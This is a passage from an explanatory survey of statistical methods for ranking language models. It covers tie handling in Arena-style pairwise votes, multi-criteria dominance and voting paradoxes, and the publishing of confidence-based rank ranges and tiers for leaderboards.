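| Dropped | 1.37 | 1.26 | 1.12 |
| Half-wins | 1.19 | 1.10 | 1.06 |
| Davidson, all ties | 1.21 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| Davidson, plain ties only | 1.43 | 1.26 | 1.14 |

A multiplier of 1.37 turns a predicted 70% chance of winning into 76%, while 1.19 turns it into 73%. For a lab comparing a new version with the old one, the tie rule therefore changes the predicted chance of winning by a few percentage points. Counting or excluding "both bad" votes matters about as much as the choice of formula. In Davidson's model, it moves the figure for versions from 1.21 to 1.43.

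The same team tested a correction that gives related chatbots their own multipliers and tie rates. It predicted new votes better than plain Bradley-Terry ratings with a tie term, and almost all of the improvement came from the tie rates. Yet ratings changed by an average of only 2.2 Elo points and at most 8, and no chatbot moved more than three places. Ameli and colleagues also found that a better account of ties improves predictions much more than it changes the order. But the correction also adjusts the odds of winning, so it isn't a test of the tie rule alone.

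Two other papers from 2026 compare the rules on different data. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* ranks models with Bradley-Terry, Davidson and Rao-Kupper, among other methods, but its ties are benchmark questions that both models got right or both got wrong. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* uses half-wins and Davidson's model on comparisons collected prompt by prompt.

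The missing experiment would take little work, because the leaderbot package includes the Arena votes that Ameli and colleagues used and a function for comparing ranks between fits. An evaluator would need to run the four standard rules twice, once with "both bad" votes and once without, and publish the ranks.

### How few votes a lead can depend on

Small changes in rating matter only where leads are small, and some leads at the top of Arena have been tiny. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2026) looked for small sets of votes whose removal would change the top places. Because there are too many possible sets to try them all, they used a linear approximation to estimate how much each vote contributed to the gap between two chatbots, removed the most influential votes, and refitted the ratings. A refit confirmed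 every reversal they report, but the search can miss some.

Removing just two votes, or 0.003% of the total, from Arena data was enough to change the leader from one preview version of GPT-4 to another. If two chatbots meet 1,000 times and one wins 501 of the votes, it leads by only 0.7 Elo points, and removing two of its wins erases that lead.

Removing the votes that most affect the ranking is a harsher test than changing the tie rule. The search picks votes that all shift the ranking in the same direction, and upsets have the most influence. Under the Elo formula, a chatbot loses 0.95 units of rating when it loses to an opponent it should beat 95% of the time, compared with 0.5 when it loses to an equal. A tie rule changes the weight of every tie for both rivals, so most of its effects cancel out. The leading ranks can therefore be stable across tie rules and still change when two votes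 are removed.

Huang and colleagues fitted Arena's votes with the half-win rule throughout, so their result shows how fragile a lead can be even under a fixed tie rule. The order of two chatbots this close is unresolved, and a particular rule putting one first is not evidence that it is better. Rankings from MT-bench, which uses expert annotators and carefully constructed prompts, were much harder to overturn.

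### Whether a tie means that two models are close

Stable ranks don't show that the rules interpret ties correctly. The half-win rule, the Davidson model and the Rao-Kupper model all treat a tie as evidence that two AI systems are close in strength. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that ties depend more on the question than on how close the systems are in strength. If someone asks for the capital of France, a weak system and a strong one will both get it right, so the tie reveals almost nothing about the gap between them.

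Tang and colleagues tested four rating systems on three sets of Arena votes: 106,000 on text chatbots, 24,000 on search agents and 30,000 on models that answer questions about images. Between 30% and 40% of the votes in each set were ties. The systems were Elo, TrueSkill, an online version of Bradley-Terry, and Glicko-2, a relative of Elo that also tracks how uncertain each rating is. Each system went through the votes in order, predicting each result from the current ratings before updating them. In a second run, the systems still predicted ties but did not update on them.

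| Rating system | Search: all updates | Search: ties ignored | Images: all updates | Images: ties ignored | Average relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | 43.9% | 45.0% | 42.8% | 45.1% | 3.0% |
| Glicko-2 | 47.0% | 47.9% | 46.9% | 47.0% | 0.7% |
| Bradley-Terry | 46.3% | 47.3% | 47.0% | 47.5% | 1.1% |
| TrueSkill | 46.9% | 46.9% | 47.2% | 47.5% | 0.5% |

The last column averages over the tests on all three datasets. Ignoring ties helped every system on average, and the gain was statistically significant in 18 of 23 comparisons. Having fewer updates does not explain the gain, because average accuracy changed by at most 0.1% when Tang and colleagues skipped the same number of updates at random.

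They also checked that ignoring ties did not make the ratings worse at predicting them. Each system predicts a tie when the two expected scores differ by less than a set margin. With a wider margin, it correctly predicts more ties but fewer wins. At every margin they tried, the ratings that ignored ties gave a better combination of the two.

The gains are small in absolute terms, and replacing Elo with another rating system matters more than changing how it treats ties. On the search data, ignoring ties raised Elo's accuracy by 1.1 percentage points, while switching from Elo to Bradley-Terry and keeping the ties raised accuracy by 2.3 points. Tang and colleagues suggest that Elo gained the most from ignoring ties because it does not model uncertainty.

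Their Bradley-Terry test also gives ties twice the weight that the half-win rule does. As they describe it, a tie triggers both a win update and a loss update, for a total of 2η(½ − E) with step size η. Some of the gain may come from removing this extra weight. Elo doesn't have this problem because it scores a tie as ½.

### What makes ties more likely

To find out which questions produce ties, Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade 3,000 of the text prompts from 0 to 5 for difficulty and for subjectivity. Ties were 1.37 times as likely on prompts with a difficulty of 0, and 1.35 times as likely on those with a subjectivity of 0. If other prompts produced ties 35% of the time, prompts with a difficulty of 0 would produce them 48% of the time. The most subjective prompts produced fewer ties, and most of the other grades made no clear difference. Very easy questions therefore explain some of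 the ties, but far from all.

These labels need some caution because they come from a single model that is now old, and Tang and colleagues report no check against human judgments. The two ratios may also reflect the same prompts, since a simple factual question is both easy and objective. If hard prompts get more "both bad" votes while easy ones get more plain ties, pooling the two kinds of vote would hide part of the effect of difficulty.

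Tang and colleagues also found that the gap between two models' ratings barely predicted ties. Across all 106,000 text votes, the risk ratio stayed near 1 except in the tenth of votes with the widest gaps, where it was between 0.89 and 0.96. But this is weaker evidence against the standard models than it seems, because they also predict a nearly flat curve. If equal models tie 35% of the time, Davidson's model predicts 31.5% for two models about 129 points apart on the half-win scale, which is a risk ratio of 0.90. The paper gives the gaps as percentiles instead of points, so the curve could fit Davidson's model well if most gaps were below that size.

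Bakshi and colleagues provide better evidence that ties depend on more than strength. In nearly every range of rating gaps they could compare, related chatbots tied more often than unrelated ones. Pairs whose answers used similar wording also tied more often, with correlations between 0.36 and 0.43.

### Better predictions and the right ranking

Ignoring ties may not give the right ranking, even if it gives better predictions. Ratings fitted only to wins and losses should be good at predicting wins and losses, which made up most of the votes in the test. Ignoring ties could therefore improve predictions even if every tie were an honest report that two answers were equally good. Whether to drop ties depends on whether a buyer cares about all prompts or only those where people see a difference. Tang and colleagues do not report whether ignoring ties changed the order of the models.

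Easy questions may not change the ranking. Suppose one model beats another on 60 of 100 substantial prompts and loses on 40, a gap of 70 Elo points. Adding 50 trivial prompts on which they tie cuts the gap to 47 under the half-win rule. If every model gets a similar share of trivial prompts, all the gaps shrink similarly and the ranks stay the same. The ranks may change when the shares differ, for instance because one model went online when visitors were asking easier questions.

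Tang and colleagues recommend that rating systems take the properties of the question into account. Davidson's model can do this if its tie parameter, ν, is higher for easy prompts. If a model is three times as strong as its opponent and ν is 1, a tie lowers its rating by 0.17 units, the difference between its expected score of 0.67 and the 0.5 it got for the tie. If ν is 10, a value at which equal models would tie 83% of the time, its expected score is 0.55 and a tie lowers its rating by only 0.05. Ties on easy questions could then stay in the data without pulling the ratings of strong and weak models much closer together.

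## Comparing models on several criteria without one overall score

Elo and Bradley-Terry ratings give every model one number, so they rank every pair of models. When models have separate scores for coding, safety and speed, an evaluator can instead rank only the pairs that every criterion puts in the same order.

### Dominance

One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The models that no other model dominates form the Pareto front. According to *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), using the Pareto front is the typical way to compare language models on error rate and cost.

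The table adds a speed score for each of the four imaginary models. The last three columns give weighted totals, with weights listed in the order coding, safety, speed.

| Model | Coding | Safety | Speed | Equal weights | 60%, 30%, 10% | 30%, 60%, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 80 | 60 | 50 | 63.3 | 71 | 65 |
| Birch | 60 | 80 | 40 | 60.0 | 64 | 70 |
| Cedar | 70 | 50 | 90 | 70.0 | 66 | 60 |
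| Elm | 50 | 40 | 90 | 60.0 | 51 | 48 |

Cedar dominates Elm because it is equally fast and better at everything else, so no weighting can put Elm ahead of Cedar. In every other pair, neither model dominates, so Ash, Birch and Cedar are all undominated. Each of these three comes first under one of the weightings.

*Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (Shan, Ai and Ren, 2026) uses a stricter rule, under which one model dominates another only if it is better on every criterion. Elm then stays on the front, because Cedar only equals its speed. The paper's reason for this rule is that a buyer who cares only about speed has no performance reason to reject Elm and may prefer it on price.

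### Why more criteria leave more pairs open

With coding and safety alone, four of the six pairs could be ranked, but after speed was added, three of those four could no longer be ranked. A new criterion can remove the order between any two models, but it can create one only between models that tied on all the earlier criteria. If the criteria were unrelated and had no ties, the chance that k of them all favour the same model in a pair would be 2 × (1/2)^k. That is 50% for two criteria, 25% for three and 0.2% for ten.

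Criteria overlap in practice, so Pareto fronts can stay small. Shan and colleagues used votes from three public Arena datasets, treating kinds of task, search intents or image categories as separate objectives. They scored each model on each objective by its average win rate against the others. The last column of the table gives the expected size of the front if the objectives were unrelated.

| Votes | Objectives | Models | Undominated | Expected if unrelated |
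|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 5 | 35 | 3 | 21.5 |
| Search | 9 | 8 | 5 | 7.9 |
| Images | 8 | 12 | 3 | 11.6 |

On text and images, models that are good at one thing are mostly good at the rest. The search result is less certain because it is based on only about 17 votes for each pair of models on each objective, and noise alone can keep a weak model on the front. Shan and colleagues also propose a way to find the front with fewer votes. Their method compares each model with random opponents on one objective at a time and stops testing a model once its status is clear. On these datasets, three simpler methods found the same fronts but needed 1.2 to 301 times as many comparisons.

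When criteria conflict, far fewer pairs of models can be ranked. *Towards Better Open-Ended Text Generation* (Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues, 2024) scored over 1.8 million machine-written texts on coherence, diversity and perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. Repetitive text tends to score well on coherence and badly on diversity. The paper compared 354 methods, each a language model combined with a setting for how it picks the next word. On 1,314 Wikipedia prompts, it checked all 124,962 comparisons, counting each pair in both directions. One method dominated the other on at least 90% of the prompts in only 75 comparisons.

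### Generalized stochastic dominance

Dominance on average scores assumes that the averages are meaningful, which is doubtful for ratings from 1 to 5 because, like severity grades, they have an order but no fixed distances. Generalized stochastic dominance (GSD) instead considers every scale compatible with the data. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* (2022) used GSD to compare classifiers, programs that sort items into categories, on three quality measures and 16 datasets. *Statistical Multicriteria Benchmarking via the GSD-Front* (Jansen, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2024) defined the GSD-front, the set of models that no other model dominates under GSD, and a test for whether a model belongs to it.

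A scale is a function u that turns a result with several scores into one number. GSD allows every u that meets two conditions:

- A result that is at least as good as another on every criterion gets at least as high a value.
- A larger improvement adds at least as much value as a smaller one. For criteria with meaningful differences, such as accuracy, "larger" refers to the size of the gain. For criteria that only have an order, such as ratings, the larger improvement must start no higher and end no lower than the smaller one.

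Model A then dominates model B if:

average u(A) ≥ average u(B) for every allowed u

The averages run over datasets or prompts, and A's average must be strictly higher for at least one u. The GSD front consists of the models that no other model dominates in this way.

Jansen and colleagues illustrate this with three classifiers, giving the accuracy and training speed of each on four datasets.

| Dataset | Classifier C1 | Classifier C2 | Classifier C3 |
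|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70, slow | 0.75, slow | 0.99, slow |
| 2 | 0.80, medium | 0.85, fast | 0.91, fast |
| 3 | 0.90, fast | 0.91, fast | 0.85, fast |
| 4 | 0.95, slow | 0.96, slow | 0.75, slow |

C2 dominates C1 on every dataset, but C2 and C3 each beat the other on two. Three of C3's results match three of C2's, but on different datasets. Both remaining results are slow, but C3's is 0.99 and C2's is 0.96. Every allowed scale therefore gives C3 the higher average, and only C3 is on the GSD front.

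Jansen and colleagues prove that the GSD front is never larger than the Pareto front. But their Pareto front drops a classifier only if a single rival dominates it on every dataset, and GSD can still leave more models undominated than a comparison of average scores does. If differences are meaningful on every criterion and scores can take any value in their range, the allowed scales are just the weighted sums, and GSD gives the same order as dominance on averages. When some criteria give only an order, GSD can leave more pairs of models unranked.

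GSD needs no weights, but the evaluator still has to decide for which criteria the size of a difference is meaningful. Treating differences on a 1-to-5 rating as meaningful will order more pairs of models, perhaps wrongly. GSD also doesn't account for which dataset produced which result, so the datasets must be a fair sample of the tasks that buyers will face. For example, GSD discards C2, even though it is the best choice for a buyer whose work resembles dataset 4.

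The statistical test starts from the hypothesis that a model is not on the front, which means that some rival is at least as good on every scale. For each rival, the test finds the scale that favours the rival least:

d = minimum over u of (average u(rival) − average u(model))

If d is well below zero, the model beats that rival on at least one scale. The test randomly reassigns results between the two models many times to estimate how low d could fall by chance. The model must pass this test against every rival.

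Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text*, applied the test to human writing. For 50 prompts, half from Wikipedia and half from news articles, they compared the human continuation with five by the model Qwen 2.5 7B, each produced with a different method of picking words. The criteria were an automatic score called Q*Text and blind ratings from 1 to 5 by two of the researchers. Human text passed the test against all five methods at the 5% level. This shows only that none of the methods was at least as good as human text by every standard, not that human text was the best. The result would hold if at most one of the 50 prompts came from a different source than the rest.

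GSD avoids weighing Q*Text against the two raters, but Q*Text is itself a weighted mixture of coherence, diversity and perplexity. Garces Arias and colleagues had tuned its nine parameters to match human ratings.

Exact dominance can also fail because of a few bad results. *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking* (Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues, 2024) uses a related kind of dominance, but measures how badly one model violates it on a scale from 0 to 1 and accepts small violations. Its test also accounts for how the metrics vary together, information an evaluator loses by merging them into one score first.

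### Depth functions for partial orders

Each prompt in the 2024 study gives a partial order of the methods, and the researchers tried two ways of summarizing these orders. One was an extended Bradley-Terry model with Davidson's tie parameter. It counts a win when one method dominates another on a prompt and a tie otherwise, including when the two are incomparable. On the Wikipedia prompts, the four strongest methods all used Mistral 7B with contrastive search, which chooses among a fixed number of likely next words and penalizes repetition.

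| Repetition penalty | Candidate words | Estimated strength |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 15 | 0.047 |
| 0.4 | 3 | 0.037 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 0.035 |
| 0.4 | 20 | 0.030 |

Two of these settings share a penalty of 0.4, and the model ranks the one with 3 candidates above the one with 20. Their strengths imply that the 3-candidate setting wins about 56% of the prompts on which one of the two dominates the other.

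The other summary uses a depth function, which measures how central an observation is, much as the median is central in a list of numbers. The researchers used the union-free generic depth, which works on whole partial orders. It checks whether a candidate order lies between the members of selected sets of observed orders, meaning that it contains every relation the members all share and no relation they all lack. Suppose Ash is ahead of Birch on one prompt and ahead of Cedar on another, and neither prompt gives any other relation. An order with just these two relations lies between the two observed orders, and so does an order with no relations, but an order with Birch ahead of Ash doesn't. The candidate's depth is the share of sets for which it passes this check, with more weight on sets whose orders occur often.

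Because the calculation is slow, the researchers applied it only to the four methods in the table. The deepest order, with a depth of 0.977, left all four incomparable. The least deep order put 3 candidates ahead of 20, as the Bradley-Terry model did.

They conclude that the four methods are incomparable and describe the least deep order as an outlier. But according to their appendix, that order was the most common, occurring on 646 of the 1,314 prompts, while the deepest order occurred on one. The deepest order has no relations, so it fits any set of orders that have no relation in common, and nearly every set was of that kind. Depth therefore shows that no relation holds consistently across prompts, not what happens on a typical prompt. A simple count is more useful here because it shows that 3 candidates beat 20 on about half the prompts.

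Depth has two advantages over the Bradley-Terry model. It treats all the comparisons on one prompt as a single observation instead of assuming they are independent, and its summary can leave pairs of models unranked. An evaluator who reports depth should also report how often each order occurs.

### Cycles and unstable ranks

To get a full ranking without choosing weights, an evaluator can let each criterion vote. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, show what can go wrong, using results from HELM, a public framework that records several metrics for each model. They used its data on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. On formal logic, three older models had these results:

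| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Output length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

GPT-4, Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5 can be compared on accuracy, time and output length, where shorter times and outputs are better. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Majority voting across the three criteria therefore produces a cycle, so no ranking agrees with all three results. Majority voting also doesn't account for the size of each difference. GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 because it is 0.08 seconds faster and its output is 0.17 bytes shorter, even though it is 25 percentage points less accurate.

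Gordienko and colleagues found a cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. They counted a subject if any of the many combinations of models and metrics they searched produced a cycle, so the figure overstates how often an evaluator would meet one. When they tested 83 sets of models with 42 sets of metrics, majority voting gave a consistent order in 94% of cases.

Averaging each model's ranks across the criteria always avoids cycles, but the order of two models can then depend on a third. Among the four imaginary models, Ash has an average rank of 2.00 and Cedar 2.17, so Ash is ahead of Cedar. A fifth model, Larch, scores 45 on coding, 35 on safety and 70 on speed. Adding Larch worsens Ash's average rank to 2.33, because Larch is faster than Ash. Cedar's average stays the same, because Larch is worse than Cedar on every criterion, so Cedar is now ahead of Ash.

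The same thing happened in the HELM data. On world history, adding Llama-2 to 15 other models moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Llama-2 was less accurate than all 15, but it was faster than Claude 3 Opus. In 44 of the 57 subjects, adding one model reversed the order of at least two others.

### When a consistent ranking is possible

These problems are examples of Arrow's theorem, which the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. Suppose there are at least three models and two criteria, and a rule must produce a consistent ranking from every possible combination of criterion rankings. The theorem proves that no such rule can meet all of these conditions:

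- If every criterion favours one model over another, so does the overall ranking.
- The order of two models depends only on how the criteria rank those two.
- No single criterion always decides the result.

Real criteria don't produce every possible combination, so majority voting can still produce a consistent ranking. Gordienko and colleagues give three conditions, any one of which guarantees this. The first two also require an odd number of criteria.

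- **Single-peaked:** the evaluator can arrange the models in a line so that, on every criterion, models rank lower the further they are from that criterion's favourite.
- **Group-separable:** any set of three or more models contains a smaller group that each criterion puts entirely above or entirely below the rest.
- **Distance-restricted:** any two criteria disagree on at most one pair of models.

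The four imaginary models' scores are single-peaked on each criterion when the models are ordered Birch, Ash, Cedar, Elm. Along that order, safety falls, speed never falls, and coding peaks at Ash. Majority voting across the criteria ranks the models Ash, Cedar, Birch, Elm, and adding Larch cannot change the order of those four. But Cedar has the highest total under equal weights, because its 40-point lead over Ash in speed is larger than its 10-point deficits in safety and coding combined.

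How often the conditions hold depends heavily on the choice of metrics. These are the percentages of cases with three metrics:

| Metrics | Single-peaked | Group-separable | Consistent majority order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three for accuracy | 99.98 | 99.77 | 100.00 |
| Two for accuracy, one for efficiency | 82.39 | 88.33 | 99.94 |
| One for accuracy, two for efficiency | 39.79 | 53.61 | 80.84 |

The figures in the first two rows are less encouraging than they look because the accuracy metrics are close variants, differing mainly in how much extra text or odd formatting they allow in an answer. Two of them will usually outvote one efficiency metric, so the ranking is consistent largely because it is a ranking by accuracy. Consistent orders are also less common in larger comparisons. With nine models, their share was 80% for three metrics and 58% for four.

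If none of the conditions holds, Gordienko and colleagues recommend checking the majority results directly, since they may be consistent anyway. If they are not, one model may still beat every other. If none does, the evaluator can publish a shortlist, the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. Gordienko and colleagues compared seven classifiers on accuracy, training time and prediction time, using 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine-learning tasks. Majority voting gave a full order on 40 datasets and a single winner on another 21. On 18 of the remaining 19, the shortlist had fewer than seven classifiers.

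### The case for a single ranking

Most buyers have to choose one model, so when three are undominated, somebody still has to weigh the criteria. Readers can criticize and change a published formula for doing so more easily than a private judgment. Methods that set no explicit weights can still imply them. Majority voting, for example, gives every metric one vote, so adding a second accuracy metric doubles the weight of accuracy. A weighted total is a reasonable tool for a company that is choosing a model for its own use and knows what it values.

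The argument is weaker for a public leaderboard. Buyers need different weights, so one published set will suit only some of them. Publishing the weights doesn't make them right, as the invented points for OpenAI's capability levels showed. Jansen and colleagues add that a choice based on a weighted sum is doubtful whenever the weights aren't fully justified, especially when some criteria only rank the models.

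Weighted totals can also hide a good compromise. Suppose Fir scores 65 on coding, 65 on safety and 45 on speed. No model dominates it, but no choice of weights puts it first, because the average of Ash's and Birch's scores is 70, 70 and 45. Yet a buyer who needs at least 65 on both coding and safety can use only Fir.

Evaluators can also publish a range of weights instead of a single set. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) describes a benchmark design that lets users request a comparison under any weights from a stated family. Suppose buyers agree that coding, safety and speed each deserve at least 30% of the weight. The evaluator needs to check only the three extreme cases, in which one criterion gets 40% and the others 30% each, because totals change linearly between them. Cedar leads by at least 5 points in all three, so it comes first throughout the range. If a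 buyer gives speed only 10%, Ash comes first when coding gets more than 42.5% of the weight, and Birch comes first when coding gets less.

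## Publishing tiers and rank ranges

Most leaderboards print one list sorted by score, even when the data support much less than a full order. In *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) report that the top model on Arena's mathematics leaderboard in October 2026 could have held any rank from 1 to 29. The top five models averaged 27 possible ranks each. To publish such a result honestly, the evaluator has to show which models the data separate.

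### When intervals overlap

A simple rule ranks one model above another only if its whole confidence interval, the range of scores plausible given the data, lies above the other's. Mathematicians call this kind of partial order an interval order.

| Model | Score | Interval | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1500 | 1490 to 1510 | 1–2 |
| B | 1490 | 1480 to 1500 | 1–3 |
| C | 1478 | 1468 to 1488 | 2–3 |

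Model A's range can overlap model B's, and B's can overlap C's, even though A's lies entirely above C's. Overlap is therefore not transitive, so it can't mean that two models are equal.

### Arena's raw rank and rank spread

Arena now gives each model two kinds of rank. The raw rank is its position when models are sorted by score, and no two models share one. The rank spread is the range from the best to the worst rank the model could hold, given all the confidence intervals:

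best rank = 1 + number of other models whose lower end is above this model's upper end

worst rank = 1 + number of other models whose upper end is above this model's lower end

The second rule counts only other models because every model's upper end is above its own lower end. A program that also counted the model itself would give B a worst rank of 4 in a field of three.

No interval lies entirely above A's, so A's best rank is 1. Only B's interval reaches above 1490, so A's worst rank is 2. B's interval overlaps the other two, so B could hold any rank. C's interval lies entirely below A's and overlaps B's, so C could rank 2 or 3.

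Arena adds that two models are tied if their rank spreads overlap. The spreads of A and C both include rank 2, so this rule would tie them even though their intervals are disjoint. This also happens with real votes. In *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) list intervals and spreads for 45 models from a public Arena dataset. OpenAI's o3 has an interval of about 1076 to 1089 and Gemini 2.5 Flash has one of about 1058 to 1070, but their spreads, 2–7 and 4–8, overlap.

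Overlapping rank spreads alone don't show whether the data separate two models. A reader can work this out from Arena's complete table, with some effort. o3's worst rank is 7 among 45 models, so 38 models are entirely below it. With one interval per model, these must be the 38 whose best ranks are furthest down the list, and they include Gemini 2.5 Flash.

When rank ranges come from a separate test of each pair of systems, as in many newer methods, they don't determine which systems are ahead of which. Suppose the tests put P ahead of R and Q ahead of S, and separate no other pair. The ranges are 1–3 for P and Q, and 2–4 for R and S. They would be the same if P were ahead of S and Q ahead of R, so only a list of the separated pairs distinguishes the two results.

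### Cutting the list into tiers

Tiers are easier to read than rank ranges, but they form a weak order. The order of A, B and C is not a weak order, so any division into tiers misstates how at least one pair compares.

| Tiers, best first | What they misstate |
|---|---|
| A and B; C | B appears to be ahead of C |
| A; B and C | A appears to be ahead of B |
| A, B and C together | A's lead over C disappears |
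| A; B; C | A appears to be ahead of B, and B ahead of C |

One common method builds significance groups. It puts the top model and every model not significantly worse than it in the first tier, then repeats the process with the best remaining model. If A, B and C are ranked in that order and only A and C differ significantly, this method puts A and B in the first tier and C in the second. Starting from the bottom instead puts B with C.

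Ameli and colleagues form performance tiers by clustering chatbots with small pairwise dissimilarities, which they derive from their model with covariance. A simpler version using only rating gaps would join A and B, which are 10 points apart, before adding C, which is 12 points below B. If B scored 2 points less, it would join C instead, although the same intervals would still overlap. The gap between two tiers may be no larger than the error in the scores.

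Sankaran and colleagues set three conditions for a reasonable set of tiers:

- No item is in a lower tier than an item it beats.
- For any two neighbouring tiers, at least one item in the upper tier beats one in the lower.
- A chain of overlaps connects any two items in the same tier.

The first three rows of the table meet these conditions, but the last doesn't. One of the three proposed methods places each item by the longest chain of wins leading down to it, which puts C alone in the second tier. The other two merge overlapping neighbours, which puts all three models in one tier.

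Merging has a serious drawback for leaderboards. In one example, six programs have clearly separate running times, but a seventh has an interval that overlaps all of them. The chain method gives six tiers, while the method designed to produce the fewest tiers gives one. A new model with few votes, and therefore a wide interval, could merge a leaderboard's tiers into one in the same way.

In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) define tiers by the same chain rule and prove that if all the reported pairwise leads are correct, a model in tier 3 has a true rank of 3 or worse. But a model in tier 1 is not necessarily ahead of every model in tier 2, and tier 1 also includes any model that has not been shown to be ahead of or behind any other. Readers will probably assume otherwise unless a note on the leaderboard explains this.

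The pattern in A, B and C can run through a whole leaderboard. *SWE-Duel* (2026), an arena for coding agents, could not distinguish any two neighbours in its ranking at 95% confidence. Yet the rank interval was 1–5 for GPT-5.5 running in Codex and 9–11 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came last. Putting every agent in one tier would hide the difference between these two, but any tier boundary would separate two neighbours that the data do not distinguish.

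Letters can show overlapping groups without forcing a boundary between them. Each letter stands for a group of models that the data do not separate from one another, and a model gets the letter of every group it belongs to. Two models share a letter exactly when the data do not separate them. If the data separate A from C but do not separate B from either, A gets "a", B gets "ab" and C gets "b".

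### Confidence in the whole ranking

A 95% interval for each model does not give 95% confidence in the whole ranking. If 45 models have independent 95% intervals, the chance that every interval contains its model's true score is 0.95⁴⁵, or about 10%. The ranks may still be right even if an interval misses the true score, since a small miss need not change the order.

A simultaneous confidence set contains every model's true rank at once with a stated probability. The easiest way to get one is to widen all the intervals. For three models, a Bonferroni correction divides the allowed 5% error by three, which makes each interval about 22% wider. A's interval becomes 1487.8 to 1512.2 and C's becomes 1465.8 to 1490.2. They now overlap, so all three models have a rank range of 1–3.

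Testing the differences directly loses less. In *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026) point out that ranks depend only on differences between scores, so the confidence intervals should be for those differences. If the errors in the scores are independent, the error in a difference is √2 times as large as in one score, not twice as large. With the same correction for three comparisons, the joint 95% intervals are:

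| Pair | Difference | Joint 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A minus B | 10 | −7.3 to 27.3 |
| B minus C | 12 | −5.3 to 29.3 |
| A minus C | 22 | 4.7 to 39.3 |

A is ahead of C again, now with 95% confidence in all three statements together. In practice, the errors are correlated because models meet the same opponents, so Avelar Menendez and colleagues use simulation to set the width. The best rank in a model's rank range is one more than the number of models significantly ahead of it, and the worst is the total number of models minus the number significantly behind it.

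A guarantee can also apply to one model at a time. Neuhof and Benjamini tested differences between the 45 Arena models and corrected for the comparisons that determine each model's own rank. Their ranges were the same as Arena's rank spreads for 23 models, wider for 21 and narrower for one. Claude Sonnet 4's range, for example, widened from 27–32 to 25–35. The 95% guarantee applies to each range separately, so ranges that cover all 45 ranks at once would generally have to be wider still.

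*SWE-Duel* uses a riskier method. It resamples the data and records the middle 95% of each model's ranks. In simulations by Neuhof and Benjamini, such ranges covered the true ranks about 98% of the time without ties but only 66% with them. If two models are equal and one happens to do better in the data, it will also lead in most resamples, so a model's range can leave out a rank it shares with the other.

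### Joint rank ranges for language models

Researchers have applied joint guarantees to language models since at least 2024, when *Chatbot Arena*, a paper on Arena's method, used intervals with joint 95% coverage. The paper reported only the lower (better) end of what is now the rank spread. This guaranteed, with 95% confidence, that no model was ranked worse than its true rank, but models could still be ranked too high.

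*Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models* (2024) builds one confidence region for all the models' win rates and ranks one model above another only if it is ahead throughout the region. Sargent and colleagues extend this kind of approach to sites that choose the next pair of models based on earlier votes. They add a language model's predictions of human votes and use real votes to correct the bias in those predictions. The method can produce rank ranges, pairwise leads and statements that a model is among the best k, all with joint confidence. In their simulations, it cut evaluation costs by up to 53% without losing precision.

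These guarantees hold for one look at the data, but people keep checking leaderboards as they change. Khosravi and Huo simulated six equally good models and checked their ranks 200 times as results came in. Standard rank ranges with a nominal error rate of 5% were wrong at least once in 30% to 51% of runs, depending on the test, compared with 1.6% for their own method.

Their method gives an imaginary gambler one unit of money to bet, question after question, that a particular model will outscore another. If that model is no better, the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%, however often anyone checks the results. Covering all pairs takes more evidence, so with three models and a simple correction, the gambler must reach 120 units before the evaluator declares a lead. The method requires every model to answer the same questions, so it does not suit votes on pairs of answers.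 Khosravi and Huo cite a 2026 method by Gu and colleagues that does.

They also tested how much of the order among models can be established from part of a benchmark, using 395 language models from an old public leaderboard. Among the 20 highest-scoring models, half of MMLU established 50% of the true pairwise leads and about three tiers. Half of ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, established almost none.

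A model's rank range also depends on what the evaluator treats as a sample. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) compared 15 models on MMLU with 100 versions of each prompt. Treating every combination of question and prompt as an independent observation clearly separated the models. When they treated the 57 subjects as a sample of possible subjects, the ranges overlapped, and three models could have ranked fourth. The wider ranges are better for a buyer whose subject may not be in the test.

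### Drawing the supported relations

Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) publish the relations as a Hasse diagram in *Confidence Diagram of Nonparametric Ranking for Uncertainty Assessment in Large Language Models Evaluation*. With 95% confidence, the true ranking is one of the diagram's linear extensions, which are the full orders consistent with it. For A, B and C, the diagram would have one line, from C up to A, with B unconnected, so it would allow the orders A, B, C; A, C, B; and B, A, C.

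In their version, a line means that one model is better on every prompt in a domain, such as a field of medicine. A missing line can therefore mean that there is too little data, or that each model really is better on some prompts.

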